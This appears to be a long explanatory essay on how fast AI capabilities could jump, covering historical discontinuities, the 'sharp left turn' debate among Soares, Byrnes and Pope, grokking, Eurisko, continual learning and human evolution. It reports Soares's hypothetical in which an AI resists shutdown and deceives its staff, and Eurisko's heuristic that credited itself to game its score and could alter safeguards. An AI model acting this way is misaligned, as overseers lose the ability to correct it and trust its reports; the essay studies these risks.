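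The researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are too high for technology in general. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its staff updated until 2020, treats them as a loose upper limit. It also found that jumps were much more common in some kinds of measure than in others:

| What the trend measured | Number of trends | Jumps of at least 10 years, per trend | Trends with a jump of at least 100 years |
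|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 4.6 | 11 |
| A technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| A product's overall performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 0.6 | 1 |

A single feature can jump when someone maximises it at the expense of everything else. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. General intelligence is closer to overall performance, which rarely jumped in these data, although six trends is a very small sample.

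Many of the largest jumps also required huge projects. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful per kilogram than earlier explosives, but the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The best precedent for a small team is high-temperature superconductivity. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and until 1986 physicists thought none could work above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). That year, two researchers at an IBM laboratory found an unexpected ceramic superconductor that worked at around that limit. In 1987, other researchers found a related material that worked above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. Progress afterwards was about 14 times faster than before.

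The closest precedent in AI is AlexNet, an image-recognition network that three researchers in Toronto trained on two gaming graphics cards in 2012. It convinced much of the field to switch to neural networks. Yet AI Impacts, which had only two years of earlier contest results for comparison, found that AlexNet's accuracy was less than ten years ahead of the trend. Chess programs never jumped ten years or more ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018.

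These findings make a jump of many decades' progress unlikely in AI, but they provide little evidence about smaller jumps that would still be dangerous. Greenblatt equates two years of recent AI progress with a roughly 400-fold increase in effective compute. A sudden jump of that size could overwhelm any safety plan, but AI Impacts would not have counted it, because its threshold was ten years of progress.

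Grace left open whether new insights cause more jumps than steady work on known methods. Even if they do, the insight may not come from a small team. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes well-funded searches for alternatives to language models. It quotes Ilya Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet, as expecting a new age of research "with big computers". A team that finds a better method may therefore have a large data centre from the start.

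### What the results of 2026 change

In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to answer the objection that somebody would already have found a better AI method if one existed. Mathematicians had failed to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859, despite a million-dollar prize, and he thought the proof might still turn out to be simple. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the conjecture.

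The proof supports his point that a discovery can remain out of reach for a long time and then arrive. But it counts against another of his premises, that language models would remain research aids, like search engines or code editors, and never become researchers. AI systems that can solve famous open problems in mathematics might also find a better learning algorithm. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) still expresses doubt that Transformers will lead to transformative AI, but rates it more likely than before that they will speed up the search for a method that will.

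Byrnes anticipated this possibility and said it would not matter much to him, because the new method would be just as dangerous whoever found it. That is a fair point about the size of the jump. But if AI researchers made the discovery, it would probably happen at a large company with many chips, in a world that AI had already changed, so a small team and a lack of warning would no longer be likely.

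The results are also some evidence against his claim that imitation limits language models to roughly what people already know. He defended a version of that claim in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026). In an invented example, imitation raises a model's chance of completing a task from almost zero to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it from 0.1% to 90%. Reinforcement learning makes the model useful, but it doubles the success rate only about ten times, while imitation doubles it 322 times.

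On this view, AI proofs rearrange ideas that people have already developed. Byrnes wrote this in July, thinking mainly of the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem. He noted that mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand the AI's solution. By contrast, people took about 200 years to build modern number theory, and AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge in 72 hours of training. His defence would be much weaker if AI began to produce theories that experts had to study for years.

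Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about his main claim, that language models will never be able to keep working things out over long periods as people can. His example was founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. A model would need autonomous learning to do that, meaning it would have to gain lasting knowledge without anyone supplying new training data, in situations where no proof checker can verify its decisions.

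Byrnes's argument from the cortex, his hardware estimate and his figure of 0 to 30 person-years concern an algorithm that nobody has built, so results from language models cannot directly confirm or refute them. A small brain-like system that learned a wide range of skills from scratch would be strong evidence for the first two. But by his reasoning, such a system might appear only shortly before superintelligence.

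## What is the sharp left turn, and how could a system's own learning cause it?

Researchers would discover Byrnes's brain-like algorithm, but a system running it would then work out most of what it knew by itself. More familiar kinds of AI might also find better ways of thinking while they train or work, so their abilities could rise without a new design or new chips.

### Soares's claim

In his 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares guesses that some team will eventually train an AI that generalizes far beyond its training. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself, probably without having been trained on the tasks it does best. He expects its alignment to turn out to be shallow at the same moment.

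His example is an invented company, OpenMind, which trains AI systems in many video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue objectives the staff describe in English. They learn to let characters marked as operators remove them from a game, which is meant as practice for being shut down. In Minecraft, a building game, they learn not to strip the landscape bare. They also answer moral dilemmas as well as they answer any other question, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy.

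Then one system takes the turn, and its skills improve quickly in situations that its training never covered. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this lesson carries over to the new situations, but its training to accept shutdown does not. The system starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceives the staff when that is useful.

Soares expects capabilities to carry over because many different training tasks teach the same ways to think accurately and usefully. Playing a strategy game and running a simulated factory both require a system to notice when its beliefs are wrong and plan several steps ahead. Every task reinforces these shared methods, but only the game reinforces a trick that works nowhere else. Soares adds that a simple logical structure lies behind the shared methods, much as the same arithmetic applies to apples and everything else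 people share out. He compares good capabilities to an "attractor well", a low point that a system tends to slide into from many starting places. This pull toward good capabilities does not determine what the system uses them for, which is his main reason for expecting alignment to fail.

In a footnote, he says he means intelligence that is "general enough to be dangerous", not recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement is one way a system could take the turn, but people far outstrip other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

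Soares says he is summarising his position, not arguing for it in full, and his argument has a gap. If the same lessons apply to many tasks, training should push systems towards general methods, but not necessarily quickly. Successive models could pick up those methods gradually over many years. His view is also hard to test in advance, because he expects AI systems to keep improving on measures of alignment before the turn, so good results would not reassure him. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a turn, but he can't yet specify those levels.

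### What the turn requires

The idea breaks down into three main claims, and the first has two optional additions:

1. Capabilities generalize far, so that a system does well in many fields for which nobody optimized it.
   - Optional: its abilities in different fields all generalize at the same time.
   - Optional: they generalize in a sudden jump and not continuously.
2. Alignment techniques that worked before stop working during the transition.
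3. People can't prevent the transition or align the system during it, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice and can't find a solution fast enough.

The optional additions make the scenario more dangerous, but it doesn't depend on them. A left turn could therefore take a year or two and follow a smooth curve, despite the word "sharp". The first claim is that AI developers are likely to find and build a mind that can generalize this far. That is stronger than claiming such a mind is possible, which the example of human beings already shows.

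In most proposed mechanisms, the system acquires a way of learning or reasoning that improves its performance faster than the training algorithm does.

### Mechanisms during training

A network that trains on many tasks may begin with a separate trick for each. *Sharp Left Turn*, a reader's review of Soares's essay, describes how a general method might replace these tricks. Reinforcement learning strengthens the parts of a network that earn more reward. Parts that are good at achieving long-term goals are useful in many tasks, so the whole network gradually starts to work more like them. Or it may change abruptly from a loose collection of tricks to a single agent that pursues a goal.

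Suppose a network has a separate trick for each of 200 tasks, and each trick works 90% of the time. The network also has a general planning method that is slowly improving. While the planner would succeed only 80% of the time, the network mostly relies on its tricks. As the planner improves to 95%, it overtakes all 200 tricks at about the same time, and the network switches to it. The average training score rises only from 90% to 95%. But on an unfamiliar task, where none of the tricks apply, the network may go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding. The effect would be larger if the general method were a way of learning, because the network would need fewer examples to master each new task.

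This account is an intuition about training, not a finding, and the reviewer says they have not worked on the problem. The review compares the abrupt version to "grokking", which researchers have observed. In 2022, OpenAI researchers described small Transformers that learned clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks trained on part of a table of answers and soon got that part right, but did no better than guessing on the rest. In one case, accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% after about a thousand times as many training steps.

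In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed how a similar network worked. They found that it first memorized answers and then learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle, a method that works for the whole table. This method began developing well before accuracy jumped. The jump came when training removed the memorized answers, because training penalized large weights and the general method needed only smaller ones.

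Grokking shows that a network can replace memorized answers with a general method, and that its training score may not reveal the change. It also shows that a sudden change in performance can come from gradual changes inside the network. Researchers could in principle get a warning by tracking those gradual changes, though Nanda and colleagues knew what to track only after they had worked out how a tiny network solved a single problem. Grokking is much weaker evidence for a sharp left turn, because these networks found a rule that covered one table rather than a way of thinking that carried over from one field to another.

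A single weak skill can also limit what a system achieves with its other skills. Suppose a project requires six skills and fails if any one of them fails. An AI succeeds 90% of the time at five of them but only 5% of the time at the sixth, which might be noticing its own mistakes. It completes about 3% of projects. If training raises the sixth skill to 90% as well, it completes 53%. Other kinds of work that were limited by the same skill improve at the same time. The ability that goes unused until then is sometimes called a capability overhang. It resembles a hardware overhang, in which existing chips could do more with better software, except that the unused capacity is in the system's own skills.

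For this to cause a large jump, the missing skill has to improve quickly. Developers have a strong commercial reason to look for the skill that is holding their models back, and if they improve it over several models, the gain will be gradual. A large jump is more likely if nobody has identified the missing skill, or if nobody knows how to train it until a method suddenly works.

### Mechanisms after training

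Even with fixed weights, a system's performance depends on what it reads, remembers and tries. If developers give an agent a lasting memory, it gains knowledge as it works, so safety tests on a new copy may reveal little about how that copy will behave months later. Even if developers withhold this memory, an agent that can edit a website or a shared program can store information there and read it later.

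An agent could also write instructions for itself, try several versions and keep the one that works best. If this improved its work faster than further training would, most of its learning would then happen outside the training process. Similarly, people improve much faster by passing on knowledge than by evolving better brains.

A system might also learn a better way to reason from something it reads. A day's compute might then provide as much thinking as a week's did before, a sevenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency with the same weights and chips. In a small real example from 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems they gave one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Its accuracy on one set of problems rose from 18% to 79%. The ability must already have been in the weights. But the model also used more inference compute because it wrote longer answers,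 and people found the phrase, not the model.

Finally, a system may learn that it is an AI, that developers train and test it, and that it has access to certain tools or other copies of itself. It might learn this during training or from what it reads afterwards. It could then apply skills it already has, such as planning and programming, to its own situation.

| Mechanism | What changes | What stays the same |
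|---|---|---|
| A general method replaces narrow tricks | Weights | Hardware, training code |
| A missing skill arrives in training | Weights | Hardware, training code |
| Lasting memory | Stored information | Weights, hardware, the model's code |
| Notes and instructions to itself | The text it reads before each task, and perhaps the software tools around it | Weights, hardware |
| A better way of reasoning | How it uses its compute on each problem | Weights, hardware, code |
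| Awareness of its own situation | Weights if it learns this in training, otherwise the text it is working from | Hardware, code |

None of these mechanisms needs new hardware, although hardware affects how much they matter. If one copy of an agent writes down a better method, its developer can give the note to every other copy within minutes, and a company with more chips runs more copies. However, a note only helps a model that can understand and apply it, so an agent whose weights never change may improve quickly at first and then stop improving.

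### What would keep the gains coming?

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that open-ended progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that later ideas can build on earlier ones. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them new data, which is an example of autonomous learning. A system that only generated ideas would produce more and more nonsense, and one that also selected them but couldn't accumulate them would have to start again each time.

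AlphaZero, which learned chess as well as Go, had all three ingredients within each game it learned. It generated moves by playing against itself, and the rules determined which side had won. Training then shifted its weights towards play that led to wins, so it played its next games better. It kept improving without human games to learn from or any change to its learning code. But it depended on the rules as a perfectly reliable, external test of success, and no comparable test exists for whether a legal argument or a business plan is good.

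People can also select ideas by what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. Mathematicians built up their subject for centuries without software to check proofs, and their discernment improved as they worked even though nobody marked their answers. Byrnes expects a future AI to have discernment that works in any field, as people's does.

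Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who doubts there will be a sharp left turn, has described the requirement more precisely. To learn autonomously, a system must be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. Suppose a model solves a type of problem on 10% of its attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts and can always recognise a correct answer, it finds one about 65% of the time. It can then train on those answers to do better on its first attempt. If it can't tell which answers are correct, its choice is still right only 10% of the time, and it learns nothing from training on its choices. Byrnes agrees, but thinks the ability to judge must keep improving too, because otherwise learning stops when the problems become too hard for the system to judge.

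Pope expects no sudden jump, partly because language models already take in ideas from others at a rate closer to people's than to other animals'. Byrnes replies that this argument covers only the generation and transmission of ideas. Pope also thinks an AI would have to gather new evidence to move far ahead of human knowledge, for example by running biology experiments much faster than people do. Byrnes answers that some scientists have always made far more lasting progress per experiment than others, and that published papers contain a lot of data nobody has analysed well.

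Good judgement surely reduces the number of experiments a researcher needs. In PrimeScientist, for example, planning reduced the number of attempts by 29%, a modest saving. But judgement can't supply a fact that nobody has measured, so the saving probably varies greatly between fields. Byrnes accepts that there is some truth in the objection that people have made little progress in fields where evidence rarely settles anything, such as moral philosophy. AI might therefore learn autonomously very fast in mathematics and programming but slowly in fields where its judgement is poor, in which case the left turn would happen only in some fields.

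### A separate axis of progress

In a discussion below his essay, Byrnes distinguishes autonomous learning from two other ways AI can improve, scaling and automated AI research. Scaling means giving a system more compute. In automated AI research, an AI builds a different system with new code or weights. An autonomous learner remains the same system on the same hardware but knows more over time. Language models have improved every few months because people supplied new data, larger networks or new training methods. Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" for the change from AI that can't do open-ended autonomous learning to AI that can. He thereby makes a claim about the cause of the turn that Soares doesn't make in his description.

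The three kinds of progress would still affect one another. Byrnes expects researchers to start the transition with a better learning algorithm or training setup, and he would bet that it will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. The system's own discoveries would come afterwards. More chips would let it think faster or run more copies, and it could also do AI research. On his account, the new learning method would produce the turn even on existing chips, but extra chips alone would not. He therefore attributes the turn to discoveries, starting with one by researchers that lets the system make its own.

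### Eurisko, a program that worked on its own heuristics

Douglas Lenat's AM (Automated Mathematician) was an early program that made discoveries by itself. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) explains that AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic suggested looking for extreme examples of a concept. When AM applied it to the number of divisors that numbers have, it found the primes, which have only two. After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

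Lenat decided that heuristics for set theory didn't suit the new areas that AM had reached. His next program, Eurisko, stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so it could use heuristics to change heuristics. In an example from *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), the program had one heuristic that had often been successful and a second for making successful things more general. It applied the second to the first, changing an "and" to an "or" in the first heuristic's conditions. The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it wasn't useful any more often, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, tested them, and permanently kept one against replacing "and" with "or" in such conditions.

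Eurisko's best-known success came in 1981 in a national tournament of Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Each ship had about 50 design features, and a fleet could contain up to 100 ships, so nobody could test every design. Over about 1,300 hours of computing, Eurisko simulated battles, compared winning and losing fleets, and turned the differences into new design rules. Most players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but Eurisko won again. Some of its general heuristics still worked, including one that recommended nearly extreme designs.

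Lenat gave Eurisko a lot of help in getting these results. Every morning, he removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. He also said that Eurisko had mostly found loopholes in the game's rules, not principles of naval warfare.

Eurisko did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours of work, it considered around a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, but no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Lenat had also let it modify the code that controlled its own operation, which always led to bugs. One heuristic it created soon had almost the highest possible score for usefulness. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Because Eurisko's rules could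 alter any safeguard in the ordinary code, he had to put a small part of the program where the rules couldn't change it.

A shortage of computing power was apparently not the main reason Eurisko stalled. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, reported that it had run for several thousand hours in half a dozen fields. They had expected computing time to be the limit, but concluded that Eurisko had started with too little knowledge. They compared Eurisko to a campfire that dies out because it is too far from the nearest trees. Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, argued that people mostly learn things close to what they already know, so a program that knows very little learns slowly. This is why he began entering common knowledge by hand in Cyc. He expected Cyc to be learning mostly by itself by about the end of 1994, but that didn't happen.

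Language models have the broad knowledge that Eurisko lacked. If Lenat's diagnosis was right, a similar loop that uses a language model should get much further. AlphaEvolve, the agent that simplified a circuit for one of Google's chips, is such a loop. A model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting points for later changes.

Besides more knowledge, Eurisko probably needed better ways to test its ideas. It did well at Traveller, where it could test them in simulated battles, but even there Lenat had to catch its mistakes. Lenat recognised in 1983 that such a program needs a way to run or simulate experiments, and that a simulator limits what it can find. A program experimenting in a simulation of Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but would not discover Einstein's. AlphaEvolve also needs automatic tests. Better knowledge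 improves the ideas these systems generate, but they still rely on outside checks to select the good ones.

### Did the AI proofs of 2026 need an outside judge?

When Byrnes wrote his essay, no AI had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, as far as he knew. By the end of 2026, AI had solved many open problems, so mathematics is now a good place to look for discernment. Proof assistants such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so an AI that uses one gets perfect feedback, as AlphaZero did in chess.

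The largest collection of results came from an unreleased OpenAI model. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project reported in "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026) that about 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check. For the other 55%, people or the model itself had to judge whether the argument was sound. That judgement was good but not perfect. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

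This is evidence that AI can select mathematical ideas without a proof assistant checking every result, but not that the ability developed without outside judges. Developers commonly train reasoning models on problems with known or checkable answers, and the models then apply what they learned to problems that lack such answers. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a careful reader can find the faulty step in an argument without doing an experiment, so success there doesn't tell us much about judgement in business or politics.

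The proofs show even less about accumulation. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Working on one problem this way doesn't make a model better at the next. Some systems work for longer. According to The Quantum Insider in November 2026, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing theory, on the third day of a run. A system can build on its earlier attempts during such a run, but three days of progress on one conjecture is far from the open-ended growth of a whole field.

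### Continual learning in 2026

An AI system with continual learning would keep gaining knowledge and skills after its release without losing the ones it already had. The obvious method is to keep training it on its new experiences. But a network stores many skills in the same weights, so changes that teach it something new can damage what it learned before. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. Developers can reduce it by mixing old training examples with new ones, but they also have to make sure the new experiences are worth learning from, because a system that trains on its own mistakes can make them permanent.

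Most deployed models therefore still accumulate knowledge as text. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that a public model could build on its own ideas only within its context window, the text it can work with at one time, which he considers far more limited than changing the weights. Epoch AI's calculation for agents assumed a context of 262,000 tokens, which an agent writing 35 tokens per second would fill in about two hours. The agent then has to summarise its work or save it in files, and later recognise which files it needs. This can work well for project details, but less well for skills such as discernment, which even people find hard to put into written instructions.

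Developers can also accumulate what their agents learn, though more slowly, by collecting records of what the agents did, selecting the successful ones and training the next model on them. This is not strictly autonomous learning, because people outside the system choose the data and run the training, but AI systems already do a growing share of that work. If they did all of it, a company's models and training systems would together form an autonomous learner, though one that took weeks or months to absorb what it had learned. Byrnes's distinction between autonomous learning and automated AI research would then matter much less. The same process could also cause what he calls a sharp left turn, without the new kind of learning algorithm he expects.

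The clearest evidence of autonomous learning would be a system that keeps improving for months at work no automatic test can score, without its developers changing its code or hardware or giving it new training data. AlphaZero improved on its own, but only at games with fixed rules, and Eurisko stalled even with Lenat's help. The 2026 proofs are far more impressive than either, but the models that produced them had already finished training.

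## What does human evolution show about sudden gains?

Humans are the only known example of minds that kept making discoveries, over many generations, in fields evolution had not prepared them for. People did not evolve to build rockets, yet they have landed on the Moon. Soares and Yudkowsky cite this as evidence that general ability can arrive quickly and then extend to almost every field. Their further argument, that human goals drifted away from reproduction, concerns alignment.

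People who agree that humans outstripped other animals quickly still disagree about why. Their explanations correspond to the possible drivers of AI progress:

| Explanation | Equivalent in AI | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger brains | More compute | Technology improves while brains grow and stalls when they stop |
| A better brain design | A discovery by researchers, with evolution in their place | Technology jumps after a change in brain structure, even at the same size |
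| Culture, meaning knowledge that people learn from each other and build on | Discoveries by the system itself | Technology keeps improving after brains stop changing |

### Bigger brains

The earliest members of the human line had brains of around 350 millilitres, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. The average for our species peaked at 1,499 millilitres late in the Old Stone Age, a fourfold increase in about seven million years. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) reports two phases of growth in the last three million years, one from 2 million to 1.5 million years ago and another from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, with little change in between.

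Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, plot Gingerich's data with a long-term trend in which brain volume doubles about every 1.7 million years. At that rate, brains grow by 4% in 100,000 years, far too slow to explain recent history. *The brain's versatile toolbox* dates the brain's modern size and form to between 50,000 and 100,000 years ago, but farming, cities and writing all appeared within the last 10,000 years. Brains have even shrunk slightly since the last ice age.

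Bigger brains could still explain how people got far enough ahead of other apes to begin. Neuron counts allow a more direct comparison than volume. The whole-brain figures below come from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, the human figure for the cortex from *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and the other cortex figures from *The elephant brain in numbers*:

| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
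|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 8 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| African elephant | 251 billion | 5.6 billion |

The human figure is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from only four brains, all from men. Another group applied the same method to five women's brains and got an average of 67 billion neurons. Goriely concludes that the true average could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion, which is between 2 and 3.5 times the number in chimpanzees.

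*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution as a consequence of concerted and mosaic changes* reports that the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains and stands out only in its total number of neurons. This is the best evidence for the hardware explanation because it suggests that the human brain has the same basic design as other primate brains, with more neurons.

If neurons correspond to compute, the step from chimpanzee to human was roughly a threefold increase. At the recent growth rate of chip sales, the compute available for AI triples in about 15 months. Compute for the largest training runs grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, which is more than twelve triplings. AI improved enormously in those years, but no single tripling produced a gain comparable to the difference between a chimpanzee and a person. So either hardware produces such a gain only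 past a threshold that AI has yet to reach, or the extra neurons were only part of the cause.

There are other reasons to doubt that the number of neurons was enough. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans do, but 97% of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative that lived in Indonesia, made stone tools with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's. Even among primates, the evidence that more neurons make an animal more intelligent is ambiguous, according to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*.

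### A better design

The elephant's cerebellum shows that the arrangement of neurons matters, which supports the design explanation. The human brain also seems to have changed in structure as it grew. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026), a review of the archaeological evidence, reports that new features of the frontal lobe, which includes an area important for speech, appeared after about 1.7 million years ago. But the first hand-axes are about 1.75 million years old, so the tools may have come before the new brain structure. Soft tissue rarely fossilises, so researchers have to infer the brain's structure from the shape of the skull.

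*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution of higher forms of intelligence* describes the human brain as more or less a scaled-up primate brain. The brain grew larger mainly because its fast foetal growth continued into early infancy, after changes in the activity of a few genes that regulate development. A programmer could make a similar change to a neural network by editing one number in the training code.

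This makes it hard to separate hardware from design in the human case. A small change to the genetic instructions produced more hardware. Every increase in brain size was a discovery if the term covers any change to those instructions, but there is little evidence of a discovery in the narrower sense of a new kind of circuit.

### Culture

Apes also learn from one another. Young chimpanzees, for example, pick up foraging habits from older ones, and these habits differ between groups. But human culture is cumulative, meaning people improve on what they learn and pass on the improved version. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* calls this the "ratchet effect". It cites experiments in which modern people found many Stone Age tools difficult or impossible to make when they had to work out the method alone or could only watch someone else.

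Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to date the start of this process. They counted the separate steps needed to make each kind of stone tool. For comparison, they also counted the steps behind tools that nobody had inherited knowledge of how to make, including tools used by other primates, stones flaked by untrained people and stones flaked at random. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the counts, which can be set beside Gingerich's phases of brain growth:

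| Period | Steps to make a tool | Brain size |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1–6 | Little change until 2 million years ago, then growth |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 | Growth until 1.5 million years ago, little change until 700,000 years ago, then growth |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 | Growth until about 10,000 years ago |

Toolmaking clearly exceeded what people could do without cumulative culture only after about 600,000 years ago. The first phase of brain growth had already ended by then, with little change in the number of steps it took to make a tool. That number rose shortly after the second phase began, so brains and culture grew together for hundreds of thousands of years.

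Brains and culture may have driven each other. Key describes a loop in which better tools and hunting provided richer food, the food supported larger brains, and larger brains could handle more complex tools and hunting. Key acknowledges that some of the links are conjecture. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) provide indirect support for such a loop in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They analysed 285 skulls and found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in the more recent ones, as one would expect if brains and culture reinforced each other. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* instead emphasises long periods without growth. Both patterns could be real, because a weak but persistent pressure looks like a steady trend over millions of years and like bursts and pauses over shorter periods.

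Ben‐Dor and Barkai favour a different explanation, that large prey became scarcer and hunters needed more and more skill to catch what was left. They also warn that the choice of measure matters. The number of toolmaking steps was nearly flat until 600,000 years ago, but the length of cutting edge that toolmakers got from each kilogram of stone had risen sharply before then. Measuring only cutting edge would put the period of fast progress much earlier.

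In AI, one can separate the effects of hardware and methods by asking what the new chips would have done with the old method. Human evolution allows a rough version of this test. Kanzi, a bonobo raised among people, learned to strike sharp flakes from stone and to understand many spoken words, but came nowhere near an adult human's abilities, so human culture was not enough without a human brain. People with modern brains lived by hunting and gathering for at least 40,000 years before anybody farmed, so the brain also needed a large store of culture.

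### Pope's argument against the analogy

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that people made a sudden leap, and attributes it to culture. He argues that this makes human evolution useless as a guide to AI:

1. Evolution changes genes once per generation, but brains learn all the time. If a brain makes two small updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that evolution makes.
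2. In other animals, nearly all of this learning is lost at death, because only genes pass to the next generation.
3. Culture let people keep some of it. If even one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do.
4. Individual brains had been improving smoothly all along. Progress became sudden because an enormous amount of learning had been going to waste, and people found a way to save part of it.
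5. AI developers do not waste learning on that scale. They put most of their compute into training one large model, and the model's weights retain what it learns.

AI development therefore lacks the cause of the human leap, and Pope concludes that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting how fast AI will improve.

One objection to the fifth step is that developers usually train each new model from scratch. Pope replies that each new model uses far more compute than the last. If the increase is tenfold each time, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much compute as the new one, so reusing their training would save little. He also doubted that OpenAI's preliminary work on GPT-4 took as much compute as the final training run. That looks wrong for later models, since one estimate for OpenAI in 2024 assigned 90% of research and development compute to experiments. But even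 then, experiments used only nine times as much compute as the rest of research and development, and researchers remember what they learned from them.

Deployed models are a better example of wasted learning. An agent may spend hours working out how a company's software fits together, then lose most of that knowledge when the session ends. Epoch AI estimated demand in May 2026 at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, or about 6 to 126 quadrillion tokens a year. If a leading model trains on 30 trillion tokens, that is roughly 200 to 4,000 times its training data each year. Little of what models work out while processing those tokens reaches any model's weights.

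This is a lot by the standards of AI progress, though far less than Pope's figure of a billion. Much of the text comes from routine requests that would teach a model nothing, and it is spread across many models and companies. Pope is right that AI has no hidden reserve like the one he describes in evolution. But a method that let models keep the useful part of their experience could still produce a big gain, possibly within months.

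The archaeological record also casts doubt on the third and fourth steps. If culture advanced 100,000 times faster than genes as soon as it became cumulative, the last 600,000 years would contain the equivalent of 60 billion years of genetic evolution, more than ten times the age of life on Earth. But for nearly all of that time, progress consisted mostly of better stone tools, spears and fires. Either early culture preserved far less than one part in 10,000 of what people learned, or progress also required things other than preserving knowledge.

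Pope allows for a fast takeoff by two routes. AI systems might do AI research, with progress speeding up sharply once they contribute more than people do, or they might seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the previous one. Researchers can also study early versions of both in existing systems. Pope expects the gains to be narrower, too, because people became good at many things only by collecting knowledge about each one over centuries.

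### Replies to Pope

Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that training an AI is not much like evolution. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he compares the genome to the code programmers write to train an AI, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself. He imagines a designer who created people 100,000 years ago, with bodies and intelligence much like ours, and left them alone until today.

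Those people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially unchanged brains. Byrnes argues that passing on ideas cannot explain this by itself, because people also had to select the good ideas and keep building on them. He therefore rejects Pope's view that removing a single bottleneck produced a single gain. Byrnes expects that if the designer left again and came back in another 100,000 years, the changes would be even more surprising.

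This reply identifies something Pope's account leaves out, and it fits the slow start of cumulative culture. But the same history is evidence against fast gains. People could already generate, select and accumulate ideas tens of thousands of years before farming, and technology still improved slowly. Progress sped up later partly because the population grew, from a few million at the start of farming to more than eight billion now. Individual brains stayed the same size, but the total brainpower working on new ideas grew more than a thousandfold. Charles Jones described this population feedback.

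An AI company could run thousands of copies of a model that share their notes, which is a good reason to expect AI culture, if it develops, to move much faster than human culture did. However, this argument is based on how computers work and doesn't depend on any evidence from human evolution.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, makes a more basic objection about evidence. He argues that if civilisation had instead developed gradually over millions of years, with people consciously trying to maximise their reproduction throughout, everybody would worry less about sudden gains in AI. The actual history must therefore be at least somewhat worrying.

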